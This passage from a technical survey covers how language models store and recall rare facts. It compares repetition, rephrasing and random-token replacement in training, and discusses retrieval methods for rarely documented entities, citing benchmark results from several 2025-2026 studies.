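| Requirement | Popular fact | Rare fact | Gap |
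|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two tests | 99.8% | 97.8% | 2 points |
| All four tests | 81% | 52% | 29 points |

So a modest difference in reliability would look like near-perfect storage with poor recall. Results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make the effect smaller. Another experiment gives better evidence for the claim. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning adds no outside information, though it can help a model guess.

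Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rarer material in web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, just one to 45.3%, and neither to only 2.4%.

They then counted documents for each answer in a public collection, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Models failed completely less often when there were more documents for the more common answer, and gave complete answers more often when there were more for the rarer one, by about 15 percentage points per standard deviation. These results resemble those of the hip fracture detector, which did well on fractures in general but missed many of one kind. GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently stored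 some of the answers it left out, because letting it reason raised its share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

Models differ in whether they leave facts out or invent them, and inventing them is the more serious failure. *Beyond Questions* compared entities with few, some and many recorded facts in Wikidata, a public database.

| Model | Recall, least to most documented | Precision, least to most documented |
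|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24, 0.29, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.08, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |

In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave fewer of the facts about obscure entities than about well-known ones, but its statements were almost as accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 was both less complete and less accurate on them.

### Repeating a text or rephrasing it

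In pretraining, developers face the same choice between copying examples and generating new ones. If a fact appears too rarely in the training text, they can repeat the text or have a language model rewrite it.

Repeating a small amount of text soon stops helping. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text did best on new text after about five passes. By the 32nd pass, their loss had risen by 2.7 to 2.8, so the typical probability they gave the correct next token was about a fifteenth of its best value.

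Repetition does much less harm when models train on more text with fewer passes over it. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, DatologyAI (2025) trained models with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were web text, and the other half varied between models. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Other half of the training data | Accuracy |
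|---|---|
| The same text again | 45.5% |
| New web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations written by a language model | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same text | 46.7% |
| Rephrasings of the same text | 49.2% |
| The company's full method | 50.4% |

Replacing the repeated text with new text gained only 0.7 points, so a shortage of new text wasn't limiting these models much. Rephrasing gained 3.7 points, most of which must come from something other than avoiding repetition, such as a format closer to the benchmark questions or knowledge from the rewriting model. DatologyAI sells data curation and so has an interest in this result, but *RePro* (2025) also found that rephrasing beat four passes over the best original text when both used the same amount of computation. Both studies concern a general shortage of good text and don't measure rare facts separately.

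*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a comparison that bears more directly on factual knowledge. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that developed the model, trained an early version on encyclopedic text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rephrasing, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rephrasings.

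About 70% of the gain came from the single rephrasing, which was no more varied than the original. Greater variety added only the remaining 1.6 points. So when paraphrases of rare examples beat copies, some of the advantage may come from cleaner or more explicit wording. The experiment also didn't separate rare facts from common ones.

### Tests on facts the model has barely seen

Invented facts give tighter control, because they can't have appeared in the pretraining data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about fictional celebrities, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. When all the sentences were in the prompt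 instead, it nearly always picked the right name.

Fine-tuning worked about as well as prompting once the training data included rephrasings and reversals that a language model had written from the original sentences. These additions contained no new facts. Unlike copies of the original sentences, they spelled out consequences that the model could work out from a prompt but hadn't learned to use through fine-tuning.

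Another of their tests is closer to the case of a rare category. They invented a hierarchy of creatures and objects, and for some of them told the model only which larger group each belonged to. The model then had to infer their other properties, as someone who knows only that a kestrel is a bird can infer that it has wings. This remained hard, and putting the training text in the prompt barely helped. A developer who hopes an assistant can infer everything about a new intent from a one-line definition should therefore test that first.

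Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) had more success with a hand-written rule in *KItCAT*. While fine-tuning the model, they replaced random tokens in the text with others but still trained it to predict the original next token. The replacements changed on every pass, so the model never trained on exactly the same input twice. The table shows the share of questions that Mistral 7B, a small language model, answered correctly after training on text about rare Wikipedia entities or fictitious companies.

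| Training | Rare Wikipedia entities | Fictitious companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Random replacements | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| Plausible replacements | 22.1% | 21.2% |

Random replacements add no information about the facts, so ordinary fine-tuning must have failed to use what was already in the text. In contrast, random word edits barely helped RoBERTa classifiers. The difference is probably because small, repeated texts cause severe overfitting, which the noise reduces. Replacing between 15% and 30% of the tokens worked best.

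On the company data, masking random tokens (a variant of the rule) also did at least as well as paraphrasing. The paper gives two comparisons that don't quite agree. In one, masking reached 26.8% and nine times as much paraphrased text reached 22.4%. In the other, which totals the compute used, masking reached 27.6%, while tenfold paraphrasing reached 27.4% with more than six times the compute. Combining them gave the best results. But after training, about four in five questions about rare Wikipedia entities still got a wrong answer.

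### Looking up rare facts

A model can rely less on what it learned in pretraining when the prompt includes the relevant text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose pretraining data is public. Given only the question, they were more than twice as accurate when the answer was frequent in that data as when it was rare. Accuracy depended less on frequency when the prompt also included a relevant passage.

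The system that finds the passage can also fail on rare entities. Many retrievers turn questions and passages into embeddings and look for the closest match, which works badly for names that were rare in their training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, tried to fix this by using hand-written templates to turn Wikidata facts about little-read Wikipedia subjects into questions, then training an existing retriever, Contriever, on the result. They also tried keeping only questions that a second model could reconstruct from their embeddings. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages for PopQA questions, grouped by how common the entity is.

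| Retriever | Rare | Less common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| With template questions | 66.8% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| With filtered template questions | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

The gain is concentrated on the rarer entities, which the training questions targeted. Templates suit this task much better than they suited tire_pressure, because the questions differ in the name that fills the slot, and Wikidata supplies thousands of names. The test also favours templates, because PopQA's questions come from similar ones and their phrasing is mostly familiar.

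The improved retriever was better at telling apart simple but rare names, such as John X and John XIX. It still struggled with unusually formed names, for which matching the exact words can work better. Sending each question to whichever method suited it better improved results further.
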